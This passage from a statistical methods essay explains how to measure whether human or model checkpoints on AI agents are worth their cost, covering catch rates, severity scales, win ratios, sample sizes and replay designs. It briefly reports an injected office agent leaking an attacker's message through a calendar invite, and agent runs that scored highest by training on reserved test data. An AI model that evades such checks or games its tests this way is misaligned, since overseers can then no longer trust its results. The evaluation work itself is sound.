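| A | 4% | 0% | – | – | €0.60 | €0.50 | −€1.10 |
| B | 4% | 75% | 100% | €200 | €0 | €0.50 | €5.50 |
| C | 4% | 75% | 0% | – | €0 | €0.50 | −€0.50 |

Desks B and C have the same catch rate, but r is zero at desk C because the payment provider reverses the duplicates anyway. A test with planted actions can't measure r, so the evaluator has to branch real runs. In the live track of ReplayRCA, for example, Gemini 3.8 Flash stepped in on 95% of the failing runs and raised their success rate by 45.5 points, so r was about 48%. GPT-6.1 Sol stepped in on all of them, but its r was only 31%.

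Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, study software that restarts an agent when it seems to be failing. They show that an alarm with 90% accuracy can lower the success rate by 5 points or raise it by 35, depending only on how often the new attempt succeeds. These figures fit a case in which half of all runs would fail without a restart, so that the alarm stops 45 of every 100 runs correctly and 5 wrongly. If none of the 50 new attempts succeed, the success rate falls by 5 points because the 5 wrongly stopped runs would have succeeded. If 80% of the new attempts succeed, it rises by 0.8 × 50 − 5 = 35 points.

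Researchers tend to choose the interruption cost instead of measuring it. Canale and Soulis set it at 5% of the value of a successful task per intervention. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) uses 0.05 for handing a household task to an expert, which is 2.5% of the gap between success (+1) and failure (−1). It uses 0.10 for checking an answer, which is 6.7% of the gap between a correct answer (+1) and a wrong one (−0.5). A company can get a better estimate by timing its reviewers.

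### The break-even base rate

If bad actions are rare enough, even an excellent reviewer costs more than the checkpoint saves. To find that point, let f be the share of harmless tasks that the reviewer wrongly stops and H the cost of one such false alarm. Then F = (1 − b) × f × H, and the net value is zero when

b × c × r × L − (1 − b) × f × H − K = 0.

Collecting the terms that contain b gives the break-even base rate:

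b* = (K + f × H) / (c × r × L + f × H).

At desk B the break-even rate is 0.50 / (0.75 × 200) = 0.33%, or about three duplicates per 1,000 refunds. The desk gets 40 per 1,000, so the checkpoint easily pays for itself. If the supervisor also refused 2% of legitimate refunds, at €20 each, the break-even rate would rise to 0.6%. Without those refusals, it would be 1.8% if the supervisor caught only 13.6% of the duplicates, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands.

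The formula treats c as fixed, but because of the low-prevalence effect, a catch rate measured in a test with many planted actions is probably too high. This makes the break-even rate look too low.

An evaluator who knows the base rate but not the loss, L, can solve for the L at which the checkpoint breaks even. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) calculates such a break-even loss for failed work that gets past a final check. At desk B, the supervisor is worth having if a duplicate costs more than €0.50 / (0.04 × 0.75) = €16.67.

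The base rate per task also depends on the task's length. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps as 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ, where h is the chance at each step. With h = 0.1%, that is 9.5% for 100 steps and 18.1% for 200. (The paper says that doubling the steps more than doubles the risk, but its formula gives slightly less than double.) It also warns that estimates of h rest on few cases and that attackers try to make past figures useless. For an agent that reads outside emails or web pages, a range of base rates therefore reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure.

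### Grading severity

Unlike a duplicate refund, a leaked document usually has no clear dollar cost. Evaluators therefore sort harms into levels and give each level a severity weight, a number for how bad it is relative to the other levels.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades a run from L0 to L6 by the worst thing the agent did. L0 means no harm. L1 means a control blocked a harmful action before it took effect, so refusing approval can turn an L4 into an L1. The higher levels depend on whether the action is reversible, whether it reaches other people and whether it gives someone lasting access.

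*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also grades actions by reversibility and reach, and adds weights to measure how many unneeded actions a permission system would let an agent take.

| Kind of action | Owiredu-Ashley's level | Sharma and colleagues' tier | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, affects only the user | L2 | H1 | 1 |
| Irreversible, affects only the user | L3 | H3 | 9 |
| Reversible, reaches someone else | L4 | H2 | 3 |
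| Irreversible, reaches someone else | L4 | H4 | 27 |
| Gives someone lasting access | L5 | no separate tier | – |
| Chain of increasingly harmful actions | L6 | no separate tier | – |

The two scales differ on the middle rows. Owiredu-Ashley's scale ranks adding an outsider to a calendar event above deleting the user's only copy of a file, while the other scale gives the deletion three times as much weight as adding the outsider. Either order could be reasonable, for example for a hospital that fears disclosure more or a film studio that fears deletion more.

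Sharma and colleagues recalculated their results with five other sets of weights. The ranking of the permission systems stayed fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.67 when all harms counted equally and 0.78 to 0.93 when worse tiers still counted more. They conclude that the order of the tiers matters more than the exact weights. This is more reassuring for someone choosing between permission systems than for someone deciding whether a checkpoint is worth having, because the scores themselves changed a lot. Claude Code's automated check let through 30% of the unneeded actions with the original weights and 54% with equal ones.

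Neither scale gives much weight to the size of the harm. *AURA-Eval* (2026) separates an action's direct harm, such as the loss of $500 or $500,000 in a transfer, from the number of people it affects and how vulnerable they are. It also distinguishes restoring data from undoing the consequences; a company can retract an email to a journalist, for example, but not the resulting article.

Grading severity can still show harm that a success rate misses. In Owiredu-Ashley's tests, attackers planted instructions in material that an office agent would read. Removing the agent's email tool cut successful attacks on GPT-4o mini from 40% to 0%. But in one of the 55 protected runs, the agent got the attacker's message out by inviting an outside address to a calendar event, which the benchmark didn't count as a success. Another defence, which marks outside text so the model can tell it from instructions,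 cut successful attacks from 48% to 40%, while runs graded L5 or L6 rose from one in 50 to three in 50. A rise that small could easily be chance, but an approval step could have the same weakness if reviewers stop frequent small harms and miss rare large ones.

Someone also has to assign the levels. Three language models that read plain descriptions of the runs agreed closely with each other (Krippendorff's α of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement) and with a program that applied the rules. But all three graded every L6 chain as L4, because they noticed the worst single action and missed the escalation. The program needs a table of which actions are reversible, and the right table depends on the system. For example, adding text to a file is irreversible if the drive keeps no earlier versions.

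### Why an average can hide a disaster

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, combine frequency and severity in one safety score:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × E[severity given a violation].

An agent commits a violation when it breaks a rule, such as by charging a customer the wrong amount. Each violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits a violation of severity 0.25 in 4% of tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. An agent that commits a violation of severity 1 in 1% of tasks also scores 0.99, although most companies would much prefer the first agent.

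Steeper weights would separate the two, but Rabanser and colleagues worry more broadly that averaging hides rare disasters. They therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a hard constraint. A company could likewise set a limit on critical harms and compare the net value only of designs that stay below it.

Setting a limit on harms still involves weighing harm against cost. A company that allows one critical harm per 10,000 tasks, and won't pay for a second reviewer to halve that number, has put an upper bound on what preventing such a harm is worth to it. Checking whether the limit is met also takes a very large number of runs.

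### An example that depends on one weight

Suppose an evaluator has measured how many harms occur per 1,000 tasks at each of three levels of severity. The numbers are invented, and one unit is the loss from a minor harm.

| Harm | Without checkpoint | With checkpoint | Prevented | Weight | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 40 | 38 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Major | 5 | 3 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Critical | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1,000 | 250 |
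| Total | 45.5 | 41.25 | 4.25 | | 292 |

The checkpoint prevents 292 units of loss, and false alarms and interruptions subtract 200, so its net value is +92. If a critical harm counts as 500 units instead of 1,000, the loss prevented falls to 167 and the net value to −33.

The critical harms make up 86% of the benefit, although the checkpoint prevents just one of them in every 4,000 tasks. The result therefore depends on a weight that people will dispute and a frequency that is hard to measure. A table can show both:

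| Weight of a critical harm | 0.10 prevented | 0.25 prevented | 0.40 prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −108 | −33 | +42 |
| 1,000 | −58 | +92 | +242 |
| 2,000 | +42 | +342 | +642 |

It also helps to report the weight at which the answer changes:

(200 − 2 − 40) / 0.25 = 632.

Readers who accept the measured frequencies and think a critical harm is more than 632 times as bad as a minor one should keep the checkpoint. If they also give a major harm a weight of 50 instead of 20, a critical weight of 392 is enough. *A patient-centric paradigm and tool for clinical research* (Hamasaki, He and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same approach for medical trials and calls the line between the two answers the "tipping boundary".

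Someone who sees the results first can choose weights that give the answer they want, so the evaluator should fix the main weights before the results are in. In one heart trial, according to *Win ratio analysis for the 1-year composite endpoint*, ten physicians agreed on the order of the harms before anyone analysed the one-year outcomes. Alternative weights are also useful if the evaluator reports all of them. *Ceftazidime-avibactam as monotherapy or in combination for targeted treatment* compares two antibiotic treatments using three sets of scores and finds no significant difference with any of them, which is more convincing than the same result from one set.

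### Ranking outcomes without weights

Medical researchers have long struggled to agree on weights for deaths, strokes and hospital stays. *The win ratio in cardiology trials* (Pocock, Gregson and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that requires only that outcomes be ranked. The researcher compares every treated patient with every untreated one. If one of the two died earlier, the other wins. If death doesn't decide it, the researcher compares their hospital stays, and so on down the ranking. The win ratio is the treatment's wins divided by its losses.

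*The win ratio* (Wang, Ariti and colleagues, 2011) also describes a version for matched pairs. This version suits branched runs, since the evaluator can compare continuations from the same saved state with and without the checkpoint.

Desirability of outcome ranking (DOOR), the method that Hamasaki and colleagues recommend, sorts each patient's whole outcome into ordered categories. It then estimates the chance that a patient would do better on one treatment than on the other:

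DOOR probability = (better outcomes + ½ × ties) / number of comparisons.

The DOOR probability is 50% if the treatments are equally good. DOOR assesses each patient's benefits and harms together. Suppose a drug cures 50 of 100 patients and causes an equally serious side effect in 50. Nobody is better off overall if these are the same 50 people, whereas 50 people are better off if they are different people. Separate totals for cures and side effects would be the same in both cases. Likewise, an evaluator of a checkpoint should record whether the runs that finished the task are also the ones that leaked a file.

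In the invented example, where each task has at most one harm, the win ratio is 1.11 and the DOOR probability is 50.2%. If the checkpoint prevented no critical harms, the win ratio would still be 1.10, but the net value would fall from +92 to −158. These methods barely reflect that loss because critical harms decide very few comparisons, and a win on a critical harm counts no more than a win on a minor one. Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra (2023), in *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials*, criticise this equal weighting and note that the win ratio ignores ties.

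In this example, 92% of the comparisons are ties, because most runs cause no harm with or without the checkpoint. Pocock and colleagues recommend also reporting the win difference, which is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. In one heart-failure trial with 75.6% ties, the win ratio was 1.25 but the win difference was only 1.9 points. The win difference for the invented checkpoint is 0.4 points.

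Interruptions don't fit into the ranking well either. If the evaluator leaves them out, the checkpoint appears to impose no burden. If the evaluator ranks them last, a run with a stop loses to an equally good run without one, so nearly all the ties become losses and the win ratio falls to about 0.05.

Hamasaki and colleagues' way of presenting results is the most useful thing to borrow. Using data from a trial of two antibiotics, they report that, per 1,000 patients, doripenem would leave 27 more alive with no bad events than levofloxacin, 48 fewer alive with one, 19 more alive with two, and 3 more dead. Readers can apply their own weights to these outcomes. They also need the raw counts, because the 3 extra deaths per 1,000 come from a single death among 374 patients.

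### Net benefit over a range of preferences

When the only question is how a missed harm compares with a false alarm, a decision curve can replace a fixed weight. *Decision curve analysis* explains the method, which doctors use to judge tests and prediction models. It starts from the threshold probability p, the lowest risk at which someone would want to intervene. If a missed cancer is four times as bad as a needless procedure, as in an example from *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, p is 1 / (4 + 1) = 20%. The net benefit is

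(true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × p / (1 − p).

A true positive is a justified intervention, a false positive is a false alarm, and n is the number of cases. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the net benefit of always intervening and of never intervening.

At desk B, a duplicate costs ten times as much as a wrongful refusal, so p is 1/11, or 9%. The table compares the supervisor with the invented duplicate detector from earlier, which catches 25 duplicates and wrongly refuses 10 refunds. Each figure is the net benefit per 1,000 refunds, measured in duplicates stopped.

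| Cost of a duplicate relative to a wrongful refusal | p | Supervisor | Software | Refuse everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 33% | 30 | 20 | −440 |
| 10 times | 9% | 30 | 24 | −56 |
| 100 times | 1% | 30 | 24.9 | 30.4 |

The supervisor does better than the software at every ratio, and refusing everything beats the supervisor only if a duplicate is more than 96 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. An evaluator who shows this doesn't have to settle the exact ratio, but still has to subtract the cost of reading from the supervisor's figure. At €500, that cost equals 2.5 duplicates.

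The range of thresholds should cover preferences that people might hold. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* bases its conclusions on thresholds from 5%, where a missed cancer counts 19 times as much as a needless referral, to 30%, where it counts 2.33 times as much. The basic method covers one kind of harm, so it suits an agent that only handles refunds better than one that can also delete files and leak passwords.

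### Correcting for real frequencies

Tests usually contain a much higher share of bad actions or failing runs than real use does. In Yan's simulated day, seven of 18 actions were oversteps, and people who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the oversteps and 5.9% of the required actions. If only 1% of a real assistant's actions were oversteps and these rates stayed the same, reviewers would block about 6 oversteps and 58 legitimate actions per 1,000, or roughly ten false alarms for every overstep caught.

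To correct a result, the evaluator works out the value separately for bad and harmless cases and combines the two in their real proportions. Here is the calculation for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best live supervisor in ReplayRCA, which scored +29.1 when 71% of runs were heading for failure:

1. On failing runs, it raised the success rate by 45.5 points. It stepped in on 59 of 62, which at 5 points per intervention costs 4.8 points per run, leaving +40.7.
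2. On succeeding runs, it raised the success rate by 0.8 points. It stepped in on 2 of 25, which costs 0.4 points per run, leaving +0.4.
3. In the benchmark's mix, this gives 62/87 × 40.7 + 25/87 × 0.4 = +29.1, which matches the published score.
4. If 8% of runs fail, it gives 0.08 × 40.7 + 0.92 × 0.4 = +3.6.

The same steps for the other supervisors show that false alarms matter more when failures are rare:

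| Supervisor | Per failing run | Per succeeding run | 71% failing | 8% failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +40.7 | +0.4 | +29.1 | +3.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +38.5 | +0.2 | +27.5 | +3.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +30.6 | −0.2 | +21.7 | +2.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +27.9 | −0.8 | +19.7 | +1.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +25.6 | −0.6 | +18.1 | +1.5 |

GPT-6 Luna scores higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on the benchmark, but its eight false alarms erase that lead once 92% of runs are going well. The figures for succeeding runs are very uncertain, since Gemini's gain of 0.8 points is one extra success in 125 continuations. Without that success, Gemini's corrected score would be +2.9.

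The correction assumes that a supervisor helps a failing run just as much when failures are rare. Canale and Soulis have some evidence against this. One of their agents, Qwen 3.8 Flash, failed 8% of its late-delivery tasks at the first attempt, and they found three tasks that it failed repeatedly. When they replayed the agent's own action in those runs, 60%, 80% and 80% of continuations succeeded, so even a perfect correction at that point could have added only 27 points on average. Using that gain instead of 45.5 points would make the corrected score about +2.1. Three runs are too few to trust that number, but a capable agent's failures may well be the kind that often disappear on a second try.

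The corrected score also leaves out the time people spend on prompts they approve, because Canale and Soulis deducted points only for interventions. Runs average 17 checkpoints, so deducting about 0.2 points per prompt would cancel the whole gain of 3.6. If a failed task costs €50 (an invented figure), 0.2 points is €0.10, or ten seconds' work for someone who earns €36 an hour.

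## How many runs are needed and what they cost

After correction for real frequencies, the best supervisor in ReplayRCA gained 3.6 points. An agent's success rate can vary by that much even when nothing is changed. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran three models in two harnesses, each at two temperature settings. Each combination made ten passes through the same 500 software issues, for 60,000 runs in total. The gap between a combination's best and worst pass was 2.2 to 6.0 points. Even at temperature zero, scores had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.8 points between passes.

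Small differences early in a run can grow. In two runs at temperature zero, a model wrote the same 93 tokens and then worded its next thought differently. In one run it searched a single file and put the change in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole folder and solved the issue.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a true difference of 2 points takes about 9 passes per agent, and detecting 1 point takes 36. With that many passes, an evaluator has an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the difference is real (80% power). Each pass consists of 500 runs, so the totals are about 4,500 and 18,000 runs per agent. The calculation covers only these 500 issues, so an evaluator who wants to know about other tasks also has to allow for differences between tasks.

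*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) tested six pairings of an agent and a model, running each 52 times on the same task. The task was to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late, and the score was the chance that the finished program would rank a late flight above a punctual one. A typical pairing's scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107, more than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When two agents using the same model were compared on three runs each, the worse one came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible draws. Telling two agents apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model.

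Ten of those 312 runs broke the task's rules, for example by training on data reserved for testing, and those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs. A reviewer who blocked such a shortcut would have lowered the score. An evaluator therefore has to penalise or exclude such shortcuts before comparing the arms.

### The variance of a paired difference

Suppose an evaluator branches n tasks at the checkpoint and runs k independent continuations in each arm. The checkpoint's true effect on a task is the difference between the arms if k were unlimited. The measured difference also includes chance error from both arms.

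Let W be the sum of the two arms' run variances, where a run variance measures how much continuations of the same task differ within one arm. Averaging k continuations divides this noise by k, leaving W/k. Let B be the variance of the true effect between tasks, which exists because a checkpoint helps more on some tasks than on others. The measured difference for one task then has a variance of B + W/k, and averaging over n tasks gives

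variance of the mean paired difference = (B + W/k) / n.

More continuations reduce only the part that comes from W, while more tasks reduce both parts. If the evaluator cares only about these n tasks, B drops out and the variance is W/(n × k).

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same formula for comparing two models and turns it into a sample size. To detect an effect of size D at the 5% significance level with 80% power, the evaluator needs

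n = 7.84 × (B + W/k) / D².

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. Because D is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many tasks.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) advises setting D before the experiment to the smallest difference that would change the decision. For a checkpoint, that difference depends on the break-even point. Suppose the stops cost €2.50 per task and a failed task costs €50 (invented numbers). The checkpoint then pays for itself only if it prevents failures in more than 5% of tasks. If it prevents failures in 10%, the evaluator has to distinguish 10 points from 5, so D is 5 points. This takes four times as many tasks as distinguishing 10 points from zero, where D would be 10.

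Testing a fixed share of a benchmark's tasks can't replace this calculation, because the share needed varies with the benchmark and with the size of difference that counts. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replays published results using only some of each benchmark's tasks. On AppWorld, 15% of the tasks were enough to reach the required accuracy and coverage of decisions, compared with 90% on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Lite, even 95% wasn't enough when any difference between two agents counted, but 55% was enough with a threshold of 5 points.

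### More tasks or more continuations

Each task has a set-up cost s, which covers running the agent up to the checkpoint and paying a person to decide. Each continuation costs r, and there are 2k of them per task, so the experiment costs n × (s + 2rk). For a fixed budget C, the evaluator can afford C / (s + 2rk) tasks. Putting this into the variance formula gives

variance = (B + W/k) × (s + 2rk) / C = (Bs + 2Wr + 2Brk + Ws/k) / C.

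Only the last two terms in the brackets depend on k. One rises with k and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

2Brk = Ws/k, so k = √(W × s / (2 × r × B)).

More continuations per task are worthwhile when runs are noisy or tasks are expensive to set up, but fewer are needed when the checkpoint's effect varies a lot between tasks.

Suppose B = 0.1, W = 0.3, s = $12 and r = $1, with scores of 0 for failure and 1 for success. The best k is √18, or about 4. The table shows the cost of detecting a 5-point effect.

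| Continuations per arm (invented example) | Tasks needed | Cost per task | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,254 | $14 | $17,600 |
| 2 | 784 | $16 | $12,500 |
| 4 | 549 | $20 | $11,000 |
| 8 | 431 | $28 | $12,100 |
| 16 | 372 | $44 | $16,400 |

Running two to eight continuations costs at most 15% more than running the best number, so rough estimates of B and W are enough to choose k. Accuracy matters more when choosing n, because an evaluator who underestimates the variance will run too few tasks to detect the effect.

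These values are invented but plausible. They give a B + W/5 of 0.16, which is about what ReplayRCA's results imply. ReplayRCA used five continuations per arm, and its best supervisor had an interval of 21 to 38 points over 87 runs.

The cost of a continuation can vary widely. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that the same job on the same model cost $0.08 per run with one agent and $1.86 with another, mostly because the provider could reuse much more of its earlier processing with the cheaper agent. Continuations from one saved state share everything up to the checkpoint, so they should be well suited to this kind of reuse. If r fell to $0.10 in the example, the best k would rise to about 13 and the total cost would fall to $5,600.

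To estimate B and W, the evaluator can run a pilot with two or three continuations per arm. With only one, the evaluator can't separate B from W. The spread between continuations of the same task gives W. The spread of the measured differences between tasks gives B + W/k, and subtracting W/k leaves B. A small pilot can underestimate both B and W, so Jarmak recommends adding a margin to the sample size.

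Published advice on repetition seems contradictory. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times each. On average, a model's five attempts all succeeded or all failed on 80% of the problems, so even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) finds that repetition helps a lot. On a benchmark of 164 programming questions, two models' scores typically had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question reduced this to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers reduced it to 2–4.

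The two papers measure different things. A single model's score varies between problems mainly because some problems are harder than others, and repeating the runs doesn't reduce that variation. Subtracting one arm's score from the other's cancels much of the variation in difficulty, but the run noise from both arms remains. Wang's result is therefore the better guide for a checkpoint experiment, which compares two arms.

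However, repetition doesn't reduce the noise from the human decision. If a supervisor decides once per task and the evaluator replays that decision four times, a hasty refusal affects all four continuations. Such differences between decisions become part of B.

### When pairing helps

For two outcomes X and Y from the same task,

variance of (X − Y) = variance of X + variance of Y − 2 × covariance of X and Y.

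The covariance is positive when both arms tend to succeed on the same tasks. If it is zero, comparing the arms task by task is no more precise than using separate tasks for each.

In Anthropic's trial, a tester and the automated check judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The variance was 0.117 for the testers' decisions and 0.098 for the check's, for a total of 0.215. The testers and the check stopped the same 13.0% of commands, hardly more than the 12.1% expected if their decisions were unrelated. The covariance was only 0.009, so pairing reduced the variance of the difference between them from 0.215 to 0.197. The evaluator could have gained the same precision without pairing by using 9% more commands.

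Pairing helps much more when the evaluator wants to know what a person adds to the check. The check alone and the check plus the person differ on only six commands, so pairing lowers the variance from 0.192 to 0.006. With pairing, the person's contribution of 0.6 points has a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 1.2. With a separate set of 1,053 commands for each arm, the interval would run from −2.1 to 3.2, and the evaluator couldn't tell whether the person helped.

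Pairing helps most when the checkpoint changes few outcomes, which is usually true of a second safeguard. For pass-or-fail outcomes, Jarmak recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs in which one arm passes and the other fails.

An evaluator without pilot data can roughly estimate the paired variance as p × (1 − p), where p is the success rate. In Wang's comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models, the paired variance was usually close to this value, which is about half the unpaired variance. For an agent that succeeds half the time, the estimate of B + W is 0.25.

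A pairing is valid only if both arms get the same task. Jarmak describes an experiment in which the software repository was changed before the agent saw it in one arm but not in the other, so tasks with the same name differed between the arms.

### Sharing random numbers between the arms

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a random draw then picks one. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives two models the same random draws. Models that assign similar probabilities then usually pick the same token, and neither model wins merely because its draws were luckier.

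Sharing random draws between two models leaves each model's average score the same, but lowers the variance of the difference between their scores by twice the covariance that the shared draws create. In a comparison of two small Llama models on computer science questions, sharing draws reduced the number of samples needed for the same precision by 40%. The reduction was up to 75% for very similar models and close to zero for very different ones.

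Both arms of a checkpoint experiment use the same model, so they can share random draws, but they differ from the moment the person steps in. After a refusal, the agent reads a different message and writes a different reply, so the same draws soon produce unrelated text. Sharing draws probably saves the most runs when the person changes a small detail, such as the amount of a refund.

Even a large reduction in run noise has a limited effect on cost, because it doesn't change B. If sharing halved W in the example from 0.3 to 0.15, the best k would fall to 3 and the total cost would fall from $11,000 to about $8,500.

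The evaluator also needs control over how the model samples its tokens, which providers of hosted models rarely allow. Simulated tools are easier to control. If a payment tool fails at random in 5% of calls, the evaluator can decide in advance that the third payment call will fail in both arms. Tying the failure to the third payment call, rather than to the next number in a random sequence, keeps the arms aligned if one makes an extra call to another tool.

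Sharing random numbers can distort a win ratio. Suppose a task succeeds 60% of the time with the checkpoint and 50% without it. With independent draws, the run with the checkpoint wins 30% of the comparisons and loses 20%, so the win ratio is 1.5. With perfectly shared draws, it wins 10% and loses none, so the win ratio is infinite. The win difference (wins minus losses) is 10 points either way, so an evaluator who shares random numbers should report it.

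Lowering the temperature to reduce noise changes the agent. In one of the harnesses that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, a model solved 31.4% of the issues at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero. A lower temperature can also turn variation between runs into variation between tasks, which more runs can't reduce. In Miller's example with true-or-false questions, a temperature of zero eliminates the variance between runs but triples the variance between questions.

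### Tasks that need no second continuation

If the checkpoint never fires during a task, the difference is exactly zero, and the evaluator doesn't need to run the task twice. Approved actions don't need continuations either, so the evaluator only has to continue a task in both arms if the person changed something.

This saves far more runs than the continuations add. Suppose a reviewer changes the agent's action in one task out of five and raises the success rate in those tasks by 25 points, or 5 points overall. If B is 0.1 among the changed tasks, W is 0.3 and k is 4, a branched experiment needs about 141 tasks, of which 28 need continuations. Running every task once from the start in each arm would instead require about 1,035 tasks. In four fifths of them, the reviewer would change nothing, but the two runs would still often end differently by chance.

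The average has to include the zeros. Without them, the evaluator would report a gain of 25 points, which is the value per intervention rather than per task.

Counting these tasks as zero leaves out any effect of expecting a review, which only full runs can measure.

### Rare harms

In the severity example, the checkpoint lowered the rate of critical harms from 0.5 to 0.25 per 1,000 tasks. With separate runs in each arm, the number needed to detect this is

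7.84 × (0.0005 + 0.00025) / 0.00025² ≈ 94,000 runs per arm.

The evaluator would expect about 47 critical harms in one arm and 24 in the other. At $13 per run, the two arms together would cost about $2.4 million. Yet reducing these harms accounted for 86% of the checkpoint's benefit in that example.

Smaller experiments can still rule out high rates. If 3,000 runs cause no critical harm, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. But in the example, the rate without the checkpoint is already half that bound, so the result wouldn't show whether the checkpoint made any difference.

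Pairing reduces the number of tasks needed, but the evaluator still needs about 31,000 if the checkpoint never causes a critical harm itself and the evaluator can reliably tell from each saved state whether one would have happened. To go much lower, the evaluator has to concentrate on the states where harm is most likely.

### Choosing which checkpoints to replay

An evaluator can replay a larger share of the risky decisions than of the ordinary ones, then weight each result by the number of decisions it represents. Suppose a company has 10,000 recorded decisions in which a supervisor refused or changed an action. A program marks 500 of them as risky, using only what was known at the time. The evaluator replays all 500 risky decisions and a random 500 of the other 9,500, so each ordinary replay represents 19 decisions.

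| Decisions (invented) | Total | Replayed | Critical harms prevented in the replays | Weight | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 500 | 500 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Ordinary | 9,500 | 500 | 1 | 19 | 19 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 21 | | 39 |

Without the weights, 21 harms in 1,000 replays would suggest 210 in 10,000, more than five times the weighted estimate. But almost half of the weighted estimate comes from a single harmful replay in the sample of ordinary decisions. The estimate would have been 20 if that sample had contained no harmful replays, and 58 if it had contained two. Oversampling works well only if the program finds most of the dangerous states. The evaluator should report how many harms each group contributed.

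Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, use a more flexible version to train agents that answer questions by searching documents. A model predicts what each decision was worth, and the software replays a random selection to correct the predictions:

estimated worth = d + (S / q) × (D − d).

Here d is the predicted worth, D is the worth measured by replay, and q is the chance that the software selects the decision for replay. S is 1 if the decision is selected and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model predicts 2 points, a replay would measure 5, and q is 10%. The estimate is 32 points if the software replays the decision and 2 if it doesn't. Neither equals 5, but the estimate averages 5 over many repetitions of the selection.

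Meng and colleagues make good use of a replay budget by raising q where the prediction is likely to be wrong and lowering it where a replay is expensive. The corresponding rule for estimating an average makes q proportional to the square root of the ratio of expected squared error to replay cost. Every decision needs a q above zero, because no weight can make up for a kind of decision that the evaluator never replays. The evaluator must also fix the predictions and the values of q before the replay results are in.

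The gain from targeting replays may be small. Meng and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 decisions whose true worth they could calculate. The typical error was 0.116 with predictions alone, 0.067 with targeted replays, and 0.065 when every decision had an equal chance of being replayed. They designed their targeting rule to improve training, where it reduced the error by 7%, so this isn't a fair test of targeting for an evaluator. It does show that a rule designed for training can be slightly worse than random selection for measuring what decisions are worth.

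*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) describes another way to target trials, in which the evaluator counts the high-impact failures found per dollar. This suits a team looking for failures to fix. To estimate a failure rate from those failures, the evaluator would also need to know each trial's chance of being selected.

Human reviewers should still see the ordinary mix of actions, and the evaluator should oversample risky actions only when choosing which of the reviewers' decisions to replay. People miss targets more often when they are rare (the low-prevalence effect), so showing reviewers mostly risky actions would change their decisions, and weighting the results afterwards can't correct for that.

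### Clustering by task and by reviewer

With 549 tasks and four continuations per arm, an evaluator has 2,196 pairs of continuations. Treating the pairs as independent would give a standard error (the standard deviation of the estimate) of 1.35 points. The correct figure is 1.79, because four pairs from one task provide little information about other tasks. The simplest remedy is to average the continuations within each task and calculate the standard error from the 549 task averages.

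Tasks can form clusters too. Miller examines a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages raises the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. A set of refund tasks built from a few templates has the same problem. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

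In a checkpoint experiment, the reviewers are often the most important clusters. If m tasks share a reviewer and their results have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Suppose ρ is 0.05. If ten supervisors judge about 55 tasks each, the factor is 3.7, and the 549 tasks provide only as much information as 148 independent ones. If 110 supervisors judge five tasks each, the factor is 1.2, and the tasks provide as much information as 458 independent ones. Recruiting more supervisors for shorter sessions makes the result more precise, but they get less tired than they would at work.

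### Several comparisons and early looks

An evaluator who tests 20 useless checkpoints at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one that seems to work. The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with five comparisons each has to reach 1%. The 7.84 in the sample size formula then becomes 11.7, and the example needs 818 tasks instead of 549. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, includes this kind of correction as well as paired and clustered comparisons.

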